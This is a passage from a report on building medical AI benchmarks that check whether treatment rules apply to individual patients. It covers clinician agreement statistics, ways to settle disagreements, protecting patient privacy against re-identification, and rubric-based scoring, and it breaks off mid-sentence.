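Both effects occur in real data. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, three raters made 1,170 decisions about whether a given reason for a catheter held for a given patient, which is close to an applicability label. Their kappa was 0.61 and their AC1 0.89. Two of the raters matched the senior rater on 91% and 94% of decisions overall, but accepted only 82% and 75% of the reasons that the senior rater accepted. The gap between agreement on absence and agreement on presence was wider in *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest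 X-Rays*, where average specific agreement was 0.97 on the absence of a finding and 0.25 on its presence.

Papers often translate a coefficient into words, usually with Landis and Koch's scale, which labels 0.21 to 0.40 fair and anything above 0.80 almost perfect. On this scale, agreement between the two clinicians above would be either fair or almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the scale was arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes it as inappropriate for AC1.

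Kappa also changes with the mix of cases. If the clinicians had still split on eight pairs but agreed on 46 of each label, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.84. A benchmark that deliberately includes many exceptions will tend to report a higher kappa than the same clinicians would reach on ordinary patients, so kappas from benchmarks with different mixes are not comparable.

Builders should publish the full table of original labels, because readers can calculate every other figure from it. Alongside it, they should report percentage agreement, kappa, AC1, and specific agreement for each label. Specific agreement on "does not apply" is the most informative single figure, because in those cases a system could harm someone by following the rule. It also tends to be the least certain. If both clinicians had chosen "does not apply" for one of the eight pairs they disagreed on, specific agreement on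 that label would have been 0.46 instead of 0.33.

Each figure therefore needs a confidence interval. Zhao and colleagues calculated theirs for Med Evidence Bench by drawing 5,000 random samples of cases, keeping all the judgments on each case together. An applicability benchmark should do the same with patients, because a clinician who misreads a record may get several of that patient's labels wrong.

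Kappa is calculated the same way with four labels as with two. For AC1, chance agreement becomes the sum of π × (1 − π) over the four labels, divided by three. Weighted versions, such as weighted kappa and Gwet's AC2, give partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. They don't suit these four labels, because "cannot be told from the record" is not a point on the scale between "applies" and "does not apply".

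### How well clinicians agree in practice

For the 30 CondMedQA questions that three annotators reviewed, Parekh and colleagues report an agreement (AC1) of 0.96 on whether a question was conditional, but only 0.67 on whether the answer in the key was correct, incorrect or uncertain. All three annotators gave the same verdict on the answer in 20 questions and, judging by the reported percentages, split two to one on the other ten.

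However, the two coefficients are probably not AC1. They match the general formula with chance agreement set at one half for a two-option question and one third for a three-option question. Gwet's formula gives those values only when annotators use every option equally often, which would mean that they judged just a third of the answers correct. If the ten lone dissenters were the only ones who did not choose "correct", the AC1 would be about 0.75. The difference is small, but a table of counts would have shown whether the coefficients are AC1.

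On Med Evidence Bench, three chief physicians marked one model's answers to 159 laboratory cases, making 1,296 judgments without seeing one another's marks. Zhao and colleagues compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided wherever those two disagreed. Kappa was 0.77 to 0.84 overall and above 0.9 for calculations. For evidence application, the stage closest to judging whether a rule applies, it was 0.48 for one physician and 0.69 for the other two. Agreement on recommendations was also below the overall range, at 0.61 to 0.64. These physicians only had to decide whether an answer met a written criterion, and deciding from a full record whether a rule applies is probably harder.

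In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026), three senior cardiologists set the reference answers for 30 invented outpatient notes. Working independently, they placed each patient in one of three risk groups under European guidelines, then settled their disagreements on 3 of the 30 patients by discussion. Eight physicians, including family doctors, internists and cardiologists, then read the notes and classified the same patients.

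Weighted kappa between each physician and the reference ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Pooled across all eight physicians, it was 0.52, with a wide interval (0.28 to 0.67) because there were so few cases. The physicians' agreement with one another, measured by AC2, was 0.44. Despite the imprecision, these results show that a single practising doctor, chosen for convenience, is a poor source of labels.

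Clinicians also vary in how they judge AI answers. In *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians rated the reasoning behind a model's predictions, and their kappa ranged from 0.26 to 0.79. The lowest and highest values both came from one task, predicting deaths in hospital from structured records. The clinicians agreed well on accuracy and safety but poorly on completeness, where most ratings were close to 4 out of 5. Kappa tends to fall when ratings cluster like this, as it did in the worked example.

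More answer options also leave more room to disagree. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, 15 clinicians rated 250 outputs, most of them from AI systems, on ten qualities. Yesil (2026) reports in *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* that pairs of clinicians gave the same score on a four-point scale only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, and 59.3% to 79.6% after the researchers merged the scores into broader categories. Benchmark builders should similarly report agreement both on all four labels and on the simpler question of whether a doctor could follow the rule as written. They should keep the four labels separate, since a wrong dose is one of the errors the benchmark is meant to find.

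### Does every case have one right answer?

Zhou and colleagues argue that some of this disagreement is part of medicine. Their evidence comes from molecular tumour boards, groups of specialists who match cancer drugs to a tumour's genetic changes. In duplicate reviews of cases from TAPUR, a study of targeted cancer drugs, recommendations agreed fully or partly in 79% of cases and conflicted in 21%, often because reviewers judged the strength of the evidence differently. In a Japanese study, 12 boards assessed the same 50 simulated cases, and their recommendations matched a central consensus 62% of the time on average, but much less often where the evidence was weaker. A benchmark that accepts only the consensus would therefore often mark qualified specialists wrong. It could also give full marks to a system that chose the expected drug for a bad reason.

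A benchmark score is meaningful only if some answers count as wrong. If benchmark builders accept every departure from the answer key as a reasonable difference of opinion, they also have to accept answers that ignore the patient's kidney function. Zhou and colleagues note that the tumour-board figures don't show that the differing recommendations were equally good. Boards may disagree more where evidence is weak because several choices are sound, or because fewer of their members know the research.

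The cardiology study shows that wide disagreement can be mostly error. For 20 of the 30 patients, the guideline gives a formula for ten-year risk and a threshold for each age group. When the researchers applied the formula themselves to patient details that AI models had extracted from the notes, agreement with the cardiologists' reference was 0.85 to 0.90. Doctors can reasonably disagree about whether to operate on a tumour, but not about the result of a published formula. The eight physicians may have relied on unaided judgment, as many doctors do.

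The rate of disagreement among clinicians therefore cannot show whether their disagreement is reasonable. That requires examining why they disagreed on each disputed case, which is the purpose of the fifth step in the procedure.

### Four ways to settle a split

Suppose five clinicians label one patient and rule, and three choose "does not apply" while two choose "applies with changes". Benchmark builders can turn these five labels into an answer key in four ways:

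| Method | Answer key | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Does not apply" | Cheap, and nobody can talk the others round | Discards the minority, even if only they noticed the old scan |
| Expert adjudication | Whatever the adjudicator decides | Can recover a fact that most clinicians missed | Can turn one expert's preference into the truth |
| Set of acceptable answers | Both labels, if the panel accepts both | Does not penalize a sound alternative | Leaves out sound answers that nobody on the panel thought of |
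| Full spread of labels | 60% and 40% | Keeps all the information | Needs many clinicians, and counts mistakes as opinions |

A majority vote among a few doctors can be unstable. If 60% of all qualified doctors would choose one label and 40% the other, the majority of three randomly chosen doctors will favour the less common label 35% of the time. All three will agree 28% of the time, making a disputed case appear undisputed. Med Evidence Bench used a majority of three as its reference when checking its automated marking. That is reasonable for a check, but risky for a permanent answer key.

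Keeping the full spread of clinicians' labels avoids this but makes scores harder to interpret. If a system's score on a case is the share of clinicians who chose the same label, the highest possible score on the example is 0.6. A benchmark that scores this way has to publish the highest attainable total so that readers don't mistake a perfect system for a mediocre one.

Wang and colleagues provide the best model for defining a set of acceptable answers. Their 20 chief physicians used parts of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, an established way of collecting expert judgments. These parts included independent ratings, structured feedback and a record of remaining disagreements. For each lung cancer patient, the physicians recorded which options were acceptable, when they were acceptable, and where experts could reasonably differ.

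Physicians can still apply a key like this consistently. Two other physicians used its 240 rules to mark AI-written reports and reached the same judgment on 78.3% of the rules, with an AC2 of 0.84. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules don't cover every reasonable strategy, so a benchmark of this kind needs a way to add sound answers after publication.

The best method depends on why the clinicians disagreed. If one of them overlooked the report of the 62-year-old man's narrowed kidney arteries, the adjudicator should correct the label and keep a single answer. If they read the rule differently, the builders should reword it and collect new labels. If the record supports both readings, the label becomes "cannot be told". But if the clinicians saw the same facts and weighed the risks differently, or followed different national guidelines, the builders should accept both answers and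 record how many clinicians gave each. The oxygen-dependent lung cancer patient belongs in this last group, because specialists can disagree about how much lung damage is worth risking to control the tumour.

A benchmark can then report two scores. The main score covers cases with one accepted answer. The second covers contested cases, where a system fails only if it gives an answer the panel has ruled out, so every contested case must have at least one such answer. The builders should also publish the score expected from random guessing, since a random choice among four labels is right half the time when the key accepts two and three-quarters of the time when it accepts three.

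Deleting the disputed cases would remove most of what the benchmark is meant to test. In the worked example, dropping the eight split pairs leaves 92, of which only two are exceptions. A system could then score 97.8% by answering "applies" every time, without reading any records.

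## Protecting patients' privacy while letting others test

Patients who are exceptions to medical rules make an applicability benchmark useful, but they are also the easiest to identify. Many men in a city take a drug for high blood pressure, but few of them have narrowed arteries to both kidneys. Doctors consider age, pregnancy, rare diseases, the order of events and sometimes who is at home to help when they judge whether a rule applies. A neighbour or a journalist could use the same details to identify the patient. Benchmark builders can delete these details, but the record may then no longer support the label that clinicians gave it.

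A record's recognizability can be measured by k, the number of records in a database that share its details. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated how quickly k falls as details accumulate. They drew 5,000 patients from 133,262 computer-generated ones and revealed up to eleven details about each, starting with age by decade, sex and race, then adding diagnoses, the main drug and the year of the first visit. None of these is on the list of identifiers that American hospitals usually remove.

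After the last detail was added, fewer than five records matched for 79.9% of the patients, and 64.6% were unique. It typically took seven details to get below five matches, but only four when the rarest were added first. An attacker would still need a list of real people to compare against, and more records would match in a bigger population. But the risk matters for a benchmark of exceptions, because patients with rare conditions lose their anonymity after fewer details.

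### When removing a detail changes the right answer

Suppose two women see a doctor about Lyme disease in 2025. Doxycycline is the usual drug, except in pregnancy. The first woman had a positive pregnancy test in March and sees the doctor in June, and nothing in her record suggests that the pregnancy has ended. The second had a positive test in January, sees the doctor in December and is not breastfeeding. A common American method of removing identifiers from records deletes every part of a date except the year.

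| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | Positive test 10 March, visit 14 June | Positive test 8 January, visit 11 December |
| Label for doxycycline | Does not apply | Applies |
| Record with years only | Positive test 2025, visit 2025 | Positive test 2025, visit 2025 |
| Label the shortened record supports | Cannot be told from the record | Cannot be told from the record |

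If the builders keep the original labels, a system that sensibly asks whether the woman is still pregnant loses a mark on both cases. If they relabel the cases, both test whether the system notices a missing fact instead of whether it can use a date.

Builders can avoid this by replacing dates with day counts, so that the first record reads "positive test, 96 days before the visit". This removes the season, and the edition of the guideline then in force, which the builders would have to add to the patient snapshot. Exact intervals still carry some privacy risk, because a long series of them can match only one patient in another copy of the data.

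Family details need similar care. A frail man may be able to start a complicated treatment at home only if somebody there can help. A note that his daughter is the village's only nurse shows that he has help, but it also identifies him. Replacing it with "a relative with medical training lives with him" keeps the fact that decides the case.

Software that removes identifiers can also delete medical facts by mistake. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested several of these programs on 100 notes about children with cancer. One general-purpose detector masked 7,832 passages that annotators had not marked as identifiers, because it mistook drugs, diagnoses and body parts for names. If it masked "renal artery stenosis" in the record of the man with high blood pressure, the record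 would no longer contain the fact that makes him an exception.

Clinicians should therefore label the version of the record that testers will see, and the builders should compare those labels with the original record's. If the labels differ, the case should keep its original details and go in a more closely guarded part of the benchmark. For the 541 items in the earlier sample-size calculation, this check would take one clinician about 90 hours at ten minutes per item.

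### What American law allows

HIPAA, the 1996 American health-privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to prepare patient data so that they may share it freely. The wording is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*.

Under the first route, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, places smaller than a state, telephone and record numbers, photographs, and all parts of dates except the year, but not diagnoses or drugs. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a postal code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must group all ages over 89 as "90 or older". It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could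 identify somebody.

Under the second route, Expert Determination, a statistician or someone with similar experience must conclude that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. The expert can therefore approve a record with day counts or exact dates if other protections make up for the added risk.

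The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets no number for a "very small" risk of re-identification. Its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains that the risk depends on who receives the data and in what setting, and that some experts put an expiry date on their approval because technology changes. It also acknowledges that both de-identification routes leave some risk. Once data have passed through either route, the privacy rule no longer restricts their use, so a hospital may publish them.

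A third arrangement, the "limited data set," suits an applicability benchmark better than Safe Harbor does. Under the same regulation, a hospital may share records for research without removing dates, ages, towns or postal codes, so the records of the two women with Lyme disease would keep their dates. The hospital must still remove names, numbers and other direct identifiers, and the recipient signs a data use agreement promising not to identify or contact the patients. The records legally remain protected health information, so the recipient can't publish them.

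### European law and the European Health Data Space

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not cover anonymous data, meaning data from which nobody could identify a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Pseudonymous data carry codes instead of names, and somebody keeps the key that links each code to a person. They are still personal data, at least for anyone who could make the link. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same data may fall outside the law for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying the people. Europe has no checklist like Safe Harbor, so removing 18 kinds of identifier does not by itself make a record anonymous.

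Free text is especially hard to make anonymous. According to *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025), data holders under the GDPR should also reduce the risk that somebody links a de-identified document back to the original collection. If a benchmark keeps notes in their original wording, anyone who can search the hospital's files for a distinctive phrase may find the patient at once.

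The European Health Data Space will give researchers a common way to apply for such records. The regulation came into force in March 2025, but most of it does not apply yet. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, the Commission must adopt the detailed rules by March 2027. Research use of most categories, including electronic health records, starts in March 2029, and the remaining categories, such as genomic data, follow in March 2031.

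Researchers will need a permit from a national health data access body and must work in a secure processing environment, from which they can't download personal data. They will get pseudonymous data only if anonymous data are insufficient for their purpose, and the regulation forbids any attempt to re-identify patients. To justify a request for pseudonymous data, builders could cite the Lyme disease example, whose anonymous version no longer supports the right answer. Patients may opt out of research use, and if those with rare or stigmatized conditions do so more often, the benchmark will have fewer of the exceptions it needs.

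### How well attackers can trace de-identified notes

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tried to re-identify real patients from their de-identified notes. They ran 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, through Philter, a standard program for removing identifiers. They then trained a small language model on the notes of 80% of the patients to guess six facts: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than the median, and whether the insurance was public or private. For each remaining patient in the test, they found everyone in a patient database who matched the guesses and picked one at random.

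The model guessed patients' sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Jiang and colleagues scored its borough predictions on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 82.78 with the original notes, 78.35 with the cleaned notes and 58.57 with the diagnosis alone, so Philter had removed little of the information that reveals a patient's borough. The best version of the attack picked the right patient 0.34% of the time. Always guessing the most common value of each fact succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, about 37 times less often. In a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, 0.34% would be roughly 170 patients.

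Some features of this experiment favoured the attacker. Jiang and colleagues trained their model on labelled notes from the same hospital and gave the attacker a complete database of its patients. Two of the six facts were the year and month of the note, which a voter list doesn't contain. The test also covered only about 17,000 patients, and judging by the size of the baseline, the attacker seems to have chosen among roughly that many. With ten times as many candidates, each group of matching people would be ten times larger and the risk about ten times lower. The rate therefore doesn't carry over to the 278 million Americans living in cities, to whom Jiang and colleagues apply it to estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed.

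The attack was also limited in other ways. The model had 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and predicted only six broad facts. It did not look for a rare disease or search the web. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cleaned notes still contain some identifying information, but 0.34% is a poor estimate of the risk from any particular release.

Researchers have tried using web search to identify scientists, rather than patients, from anonymized interviews that the AI company Anthropic released. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites an attack that identified 6 of 24 scientists by matching the projects they described to published papers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an AI agent named 11 of 33 scientists in the same collection. Two of the names contradicted the transcripts, leaving nine, and the researchers were unsure of the true rate because they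 had to check the matches by hand.

Patients can also be identified from public information, though probably less easily than scientists, who publish under their own names. Palacios and colleagues cite an older study of Washington State hospital discharge data that contained no names or addresses. The study used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

### Identifiers that software and people miss

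Removing identifiers is unreliable. Palacios and colleagues had annotators mark 5,322 identifiers in the 100 notes from Texas Children's Hospital. TiDE, a Stanford program built to remove identifiers, found 75.9% of them, although it ran without the list of patients' names that it normally uses. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% and missed 211.

Of these, 61 were local, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. The number fell to 13 when the researchers told the model which kinds of local name to look for. The models also masked 414 items that the annotators had left unmarked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and found all were real identifiers, so the human answer key was also incomplete.

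A program that removes identifying details reliably at one hospital may fail at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes from outside its training data, while simple dictionary programs found 97%. Builders who combine records from several hospitals have to check how well those details were removed at each one.

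They can also test each document before releasing it. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, propose a method that turns an attack into a shortlist of suspects:

1. The auditor defines an attacker, for example a language model that extracts clues from a note and ranks the people in a database by how well they fit.
2. The auditor runs this attacker on notes whose patients are known, and records how far down the ranking the true patient falls, measured by the total probability the attacker gives to that patient and everyone ranked above.
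3. The auditor sets a cut-off that includes the true patient in the desired share of cases. With 99 known notes and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value.
4. For a new note, everyone within the cut-off goes on the shortlist.

If the shortlist for a note has three names, the hospital should withhold the note or edit it further. If the list has thousands, this attacker has learned little. Ontario's privacy commissioner has used 0.09, or about one chance in eleven, as a threshold for acceptable risk.

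The 90% is an average over notes and holds only for the attacker that the auditor defined. If the attacker uses a new model, prompt or source of background information, the auditor must recalibrate. The calibration notes must also resemble the ones under test. If a benchmark has many unusual patients, the calibration set needs unusual patients too, or the shortlists could leave out the true patient more than 10% of the time.

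### Six ways to run the test

These risks limit who can hold the records, and therefore who can test a system on them and check the result.

| Arrangement | Who can check the result | Which models it can test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone | Any | Somebody traces a patient, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Approved users, with limits on outside AI services | Other approved users | Models that users run themselves, and hosted models whose contract meets the terms | Copies on many computers, and users who break the agreement |
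| Secure research environment | People with access, while it lasts | Models installed inside | Misuse by insiders, and patient details in exported results |
| Sending the model to each hospital | Each hospital, for its own patients | Models whose owners will hand them over | Patient text leaving in logs or error reports |
| Hidden test set run by a trusted body | That body, and any auditor it admits | Any it can run or has a suitable contract for | A breach at the body or at a company that hosts a model |
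| Synthetic records | Anyone | Any | Copied fragments, if a model trained on real records wrote them |

Releasing patient data publicly makes a benchmark easiest to check but carries the greatest privacy risk. Jiang and colleagues published only their code and withheld their data, even the de-identified notes.

Approved access is a compromise, but its terms can exclude many of the strongest models. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* points out that data use agreements and hospital policies often bar researchers from sending notes to hosted services, through which most people use closed models. A suitable contract can solve this. Palacios and colleagues sent real notes to Claude models through Amazon's cloud under a business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA requires of a company handling patient data for a hospital. Under the agreement, the service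 did not keep the notes or train on them. A research group without a hospital's lawyers may find such a contract hard to get.

Sending the model to each hospital would keep the records where they are and show how much its score varies between hospitals. Each hospital would need its own approvals, computers and clinicians to label its cases. A lower score at one hospital might mean that the model works less well there, or only that the clinicians there label cases differently. Having clinicians at every hospital label the same invented cases would help to tell these explanations apart.

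Synthetic records avoid most of the privacy problem, and Weatherhead and colleagues chose them partly because publishing such counts for real patients could help an attacker. Their 133,262 patients came from Synthea, a program that generates artificial medical histories. Independent testing found Synthea fairly reliable for demographics and the services patients receive, but weaker for the varied outcomes that follow. Its records contain codes but no doctors' notes, so anyone who wanted to hide an old scan report in a record would have to write it by hand. A language model trained on real notes would write more natural text, but Jiang and colleagues warn that such models can memorize their training data and need the same privacy protection as that data.

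### A secure environment in practice

Normand and colleagues conducted their English study of medication reviews in a trusted research environment, the British term for a secure research environment, run by the company Graphnet for the health service in Cheshire and Merseyside. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* describes such environments as following the "Five Safes", a British framework for judging whether the people, projects, settings, data and outputs are safe.

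The researchers submitted an access request and an assessment of the risks to patients' privacy, and a local data access group approved the study. The records carried codes in place of names. Patients did not give individual consent, but the organizations responsible for the records learned of the study in advance and could withdraw their patients. The researchers had access from 8 June to 8 November 2025, when the health service revoked it for everyone.

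The records held only codes, which left out most of the doctors' reasons but also lowered the privacy risk, because codes don't include personal details such as a reference to a patient's daughter. The clinician who judged the cases used a program that ran inside the environment and showed the same coded record the model had received.

The models also had to run inside the environment, which ruled out closed models such as Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT. The environment included a machine with two H100 AI chips, enough to run open models, which anyone can download. The main model, gpt-oss-120b, came out in August, two months after access began, and the clinician reviewed the cases in October and November. Normand and colleagues did not measure agreement between clinicians, which they attribute to limited resources within the environment.

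Other researchers can check only part of this work. To test a newer model on the same patients, they would need new approval and the same sample. But they can read the study's instructions to the model, its code for preparing the records, and 45 short descriptions of failures. One describes a 67-year-old man whose blood pressure was 140/90 at a clinic 19 months earlier but 124/76 at home. The model recommended starting ramipril. A doctor can tell from the description alone that this was wrong, because British guidance treats home readings as more accurate. Descriptions like this can't show whether the clinician overlooked something else in the record.

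### The complaint about private hospital data

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* lists 37 benchmarks, of which 16 are public, 7 require approval and 14 are private and used as hidden test sets. Outside researchers can submit a model for the private benchmarks, and the MedHELM team runs it in its own secure environment and posts the scores on a public leaderboard. The first nine models included closed ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so keeping records private need not prevent closed models from being tested.

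Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) object in *Medmarks* that MedHELM is "largely restricted to proprietary datasets that prevent community replication". They offer 30 open benchmarks and have run 61 models on them. Of MedHELM's 37 benchmarks, 23 are public or open to approved users, so "largely" is too strong. But real hospital records are the hardest data to replace, and 12 of the 13 benchmarks that the MedHELM team built from scratch use health records.

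The objection is strongest for the answer key. Rerunning a model on hidden cases can confirm its score, but every rerun will repeat any errors in the labels. The faults in CondMedQA, such as the question whose key names the replacement drug instead of the drug to replace, were found for this report only because CondMedQA printed its questions. Such faults are more likely in an applicability benchmark, since each label depends on a judgment about a whole record.

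Open benchmarks cannot include records that a hospital will not release. Much of Medmarks, a set of 30 open benchmarks, consists of exam questions and other tasks with a fixed answer. Anyone can check its scores, but they are weaker evidence of whether a system will notice an old scan report in a patient's record. Open and private collections therefore measure different things, and a good design uses both.

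### Which combination to use

Jiang and colleagues recommend controls in proportion to the risk of re-identification, with stricter vetting and regular audits for the riskiest data. For a benchmark, this means sorting cases by this risk. Cases of common patients with common exceptions can be shared with approved users, while the case of a patient with a rare disease and an unusual family stays in the secure environment. The combinations below are proposals for four purposes.

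| Purpose | Combination | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a system during development | Public invented pairs, plus synthetic records | Clinicians' time to write and check the cases, and little evidence about real patients |
| Comparing commercial systems | Hidden test set at a trusted body, a small public sample, and an outside audit of the labels | Permanent staff and computers, and contracts with each model's provider |
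| Deciding whether one hospital should adopt a system | That hospital's own records in its own secure environment | Local approvals and hardware, for a result that may not hold elsewhere |
| Finding out how well AI fits rules to patients in general | Several hospitals, each running the same models on its own cases | Separate approvals and labels at every site |

When the benchmark is used to compare commercial systems, the outside audit answers Warner and colleagues' objection. The trusted body would admit clinicians from another institution, who would relabel a random tenth of the items without seeing the answer key. With 541 items and three clinicians each spending ten minutes per item, this would take about 27 hours of clinicians' time, compared with 270 for the original labels. The body would then publish how often the two panels agreed and correct the errors they found. It would also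 need to keep its hidden cases out of models' training data, and a contract forbidding providers to retain the cases would help.

The public sample lets outsiders see what a case looks like and how the scoring works. Builders could ask perhaps 30 patients for permission to publish their edited records, after explaining that somebody might still recognize them. Patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the sample should be used as an illustration and not count toward the main score.

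Access also has to last longer than it did in England. A benchmark that closes after five months can't test models released later. Builders should agree with the hospital at the start on several years of access, a yearly review of the privacy risk, and a place inside the environment to store the exact cases, labels and scoring code. The hospital would have to pay for storage and staff throughout, and it could still end access if a new kind of attack made it too easy to identify patients from the records.

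## Scoring free-text answers

Clinicians write a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria with a weight for each, and a marker decides whether the answer meets each one. Matching the answer word for word against a reference answer would work poorly, because a system can word the same sound advice in many ways and can put a dangerous suggestion in the same paragraph.

### Turning an expected answer into criteria

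In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), a practising clinician wrote a difficult case and its ideal answer. The team split that answer into criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician checked the weights and looked for missing criteria.

Zhao and colleagues set stricter rules for Med Evidence Bench. Each criterion describes one behaviour, and its weight reflects clinical importance and possible harm, even if the point takes only a few words to make. Its wording matches the strength of the evidence, so "suggests" and "diagnoses" are not interchangeable. No medical claim earns points twice.

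The rubric below applies these rules to the 62-year-old man with narrowed kidney arteries. The criteria and weights are a proposal.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives his narrowed kidney arteries as the reason to avoid lisinopril | 5 |
| Recommends amlodipine or another drug that is safe for him | 3 |
| Orders a blood test of his kidney function | 1 |
| Sets a date to measure his blood pressure again | 1 |
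| Recommends lisinopril or another drug that blocks the same hormone | -8 |
| Leaves a very high blood pressure untreated | -8 |

Every rubric in an applicability benchmark needs at least one criterion like the one about his kidney arteries, which tests the patient fact that decides applicability. A system that recommends amlodipine to everyone without opening the scan report can earn 5 of the 10 points here. Without that criterion, the same system would have earned 5 out of 5.

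The deciding criterion also needs careful wording. One of Ismail and colleagues' cases is a woman with severe asthma who is pregnant with twins and has pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Labetalol is a usual treatment, but it can narrow the airways. The criterion required the answer to treat asthma as a relative contraindication, meaning a reason to weigh the drug's benefit against its risk. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all failed it because they ruled the drug out. All three would have passed if the criterion had required only that the answer connect labetalol with asthma. The criterion is open to dispute, since many doctors would avoid labetalol altogether in severe asthma. If a benchmark's clinicians disagree for that reason, the rubric should accept both answers.

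Across the five cases, the models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority, but the evidence is weak. Only 10 of the 184 criteria were trivial (weight 1), and the models did about as badly on weights 3 and 4 as on the critical criteria (weight 5). The pre-eclampsia case accounted for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model failed. All three models did meet every style criterion, so a rubric with many of these would raise scores without any improvement in the medicine.

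Rubrics contain mistakes too. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), which scores decisions about hospital patients, a few criteria quoted events from later in the record and so penalized answers that relied on what a doctor could have known at the time. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* and found a rubric that took off 8 points for correct first aid. Another both gave 7 points and took off 10 for the same advice to stop a drug.

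A criterion written for one country can also be wrong in another. In a case about chest pain, the original rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers, so none of 54 answers written for Japan earned the 9 points for calling an ambulance. After physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the answers earned the points. Average scores can hide such faults. Localizing the benchmark raised the mean score by only 0.027, although 17.7% of verdicts on reworded criteria changed when the same answers were marked again.

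### Two ways to count a dangerous error

Suppose a system avoids lisinopril because of the man's kidney arteries, recommends amlodipine, orders the blood test and sets a date for the next measurement. It then suggests adding losartan if his blood pressure stays high. The answer earns all 10 points but also gets an 8-point penalty, because losartan acts on the same hormone as lisinopril.

Let P be the points earned, D the points available and E the total penalty. Med Evidence Bench gives no points to an answer that contains any listed safety error:

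score = P / D if E = 0, and 0 otherwise

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, a collection of 2,756 cases from online medical communities, subtract the penalty and cut the result off at zero:

score = (P − E) / D, or 0 if this is negative

The answer about losartan scores 0 under the first formula and (10 − 8) / 10 = 0.2 under the second.

When penalties are subtracted, the effect of an error depends on the rubric's total points. If the clinicians had written criteria worth 40 points and the answer had earned them all, the same advice about losartan would have left a score of 0.8. The cut-off causes another problem, because an answer that earns 5 points and triggers the penalty scores 0, the same as a blank answer. HealthBench reduces this problem by averaging the cases before it applies the cut-off. A perfect answer and one that scores -0.8 average 0.1 on HealthBench but 0.5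 on LiveMedBench, which applies the cut-off to each case.

The zero rule avoids both the dilution and the need to choose an exact penalty, but it lets a single verdict on a dangerous error decide the whole score. The laboratory cases in Med Evidence Bench have about two listed errors each. If a marker wrongly reported each of them 2% of the time, about 4% of faultless answers would score zero. The rule also gives a minor listed error the same score as a fatal one, so the list has to be short and contain only serious errors.

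A hospital deciding whether to use a system should prefer the zero rule, because good advice about follow-up does not make up for recommending a drug that could cause kidney failure. Developers comparing two versions of a system may learn more from subtraction, which gives some credit for the parts that improved. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, recommend a safety cap that limits the score of any answer that fails a critical criterion, whether through dangerous advice or a dangerous omission. They have not yet tested it.

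A single score is not enough, whichever formula produces it. If dangerous answers score zero, a system that gives perfect answers for 60% of patients and dangerous ones for the rest scores 0.6, and so can a system that gives safe but incomplete answers for everyone. An applicability benchmark should therefore also publish the share of answers that met the deciding criterion and the share that contained a dangerous error.

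### Checking an automated grader

An automated grader is a language model that reads the question, the answer and the rubric and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Its main advantage is speed. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts took about 62 hours to mark the reasoning on 500 questions, while GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes. With the experts' reasoning steps to refer to, the grader's scores had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.87 with the experts' scores, depending on the model under test. Without the steps, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.27. Very small graders were too generous even with the steps, giving one model's reasoning 0.70 to 0.89 where larger graders gave it 0.52 to 0.55.

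Clinicians have to check a grader against their own marking. Percentage agreement can mislead here, as it does between clinicians, because most criteria go unmet. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1. For each verdict, F1 is

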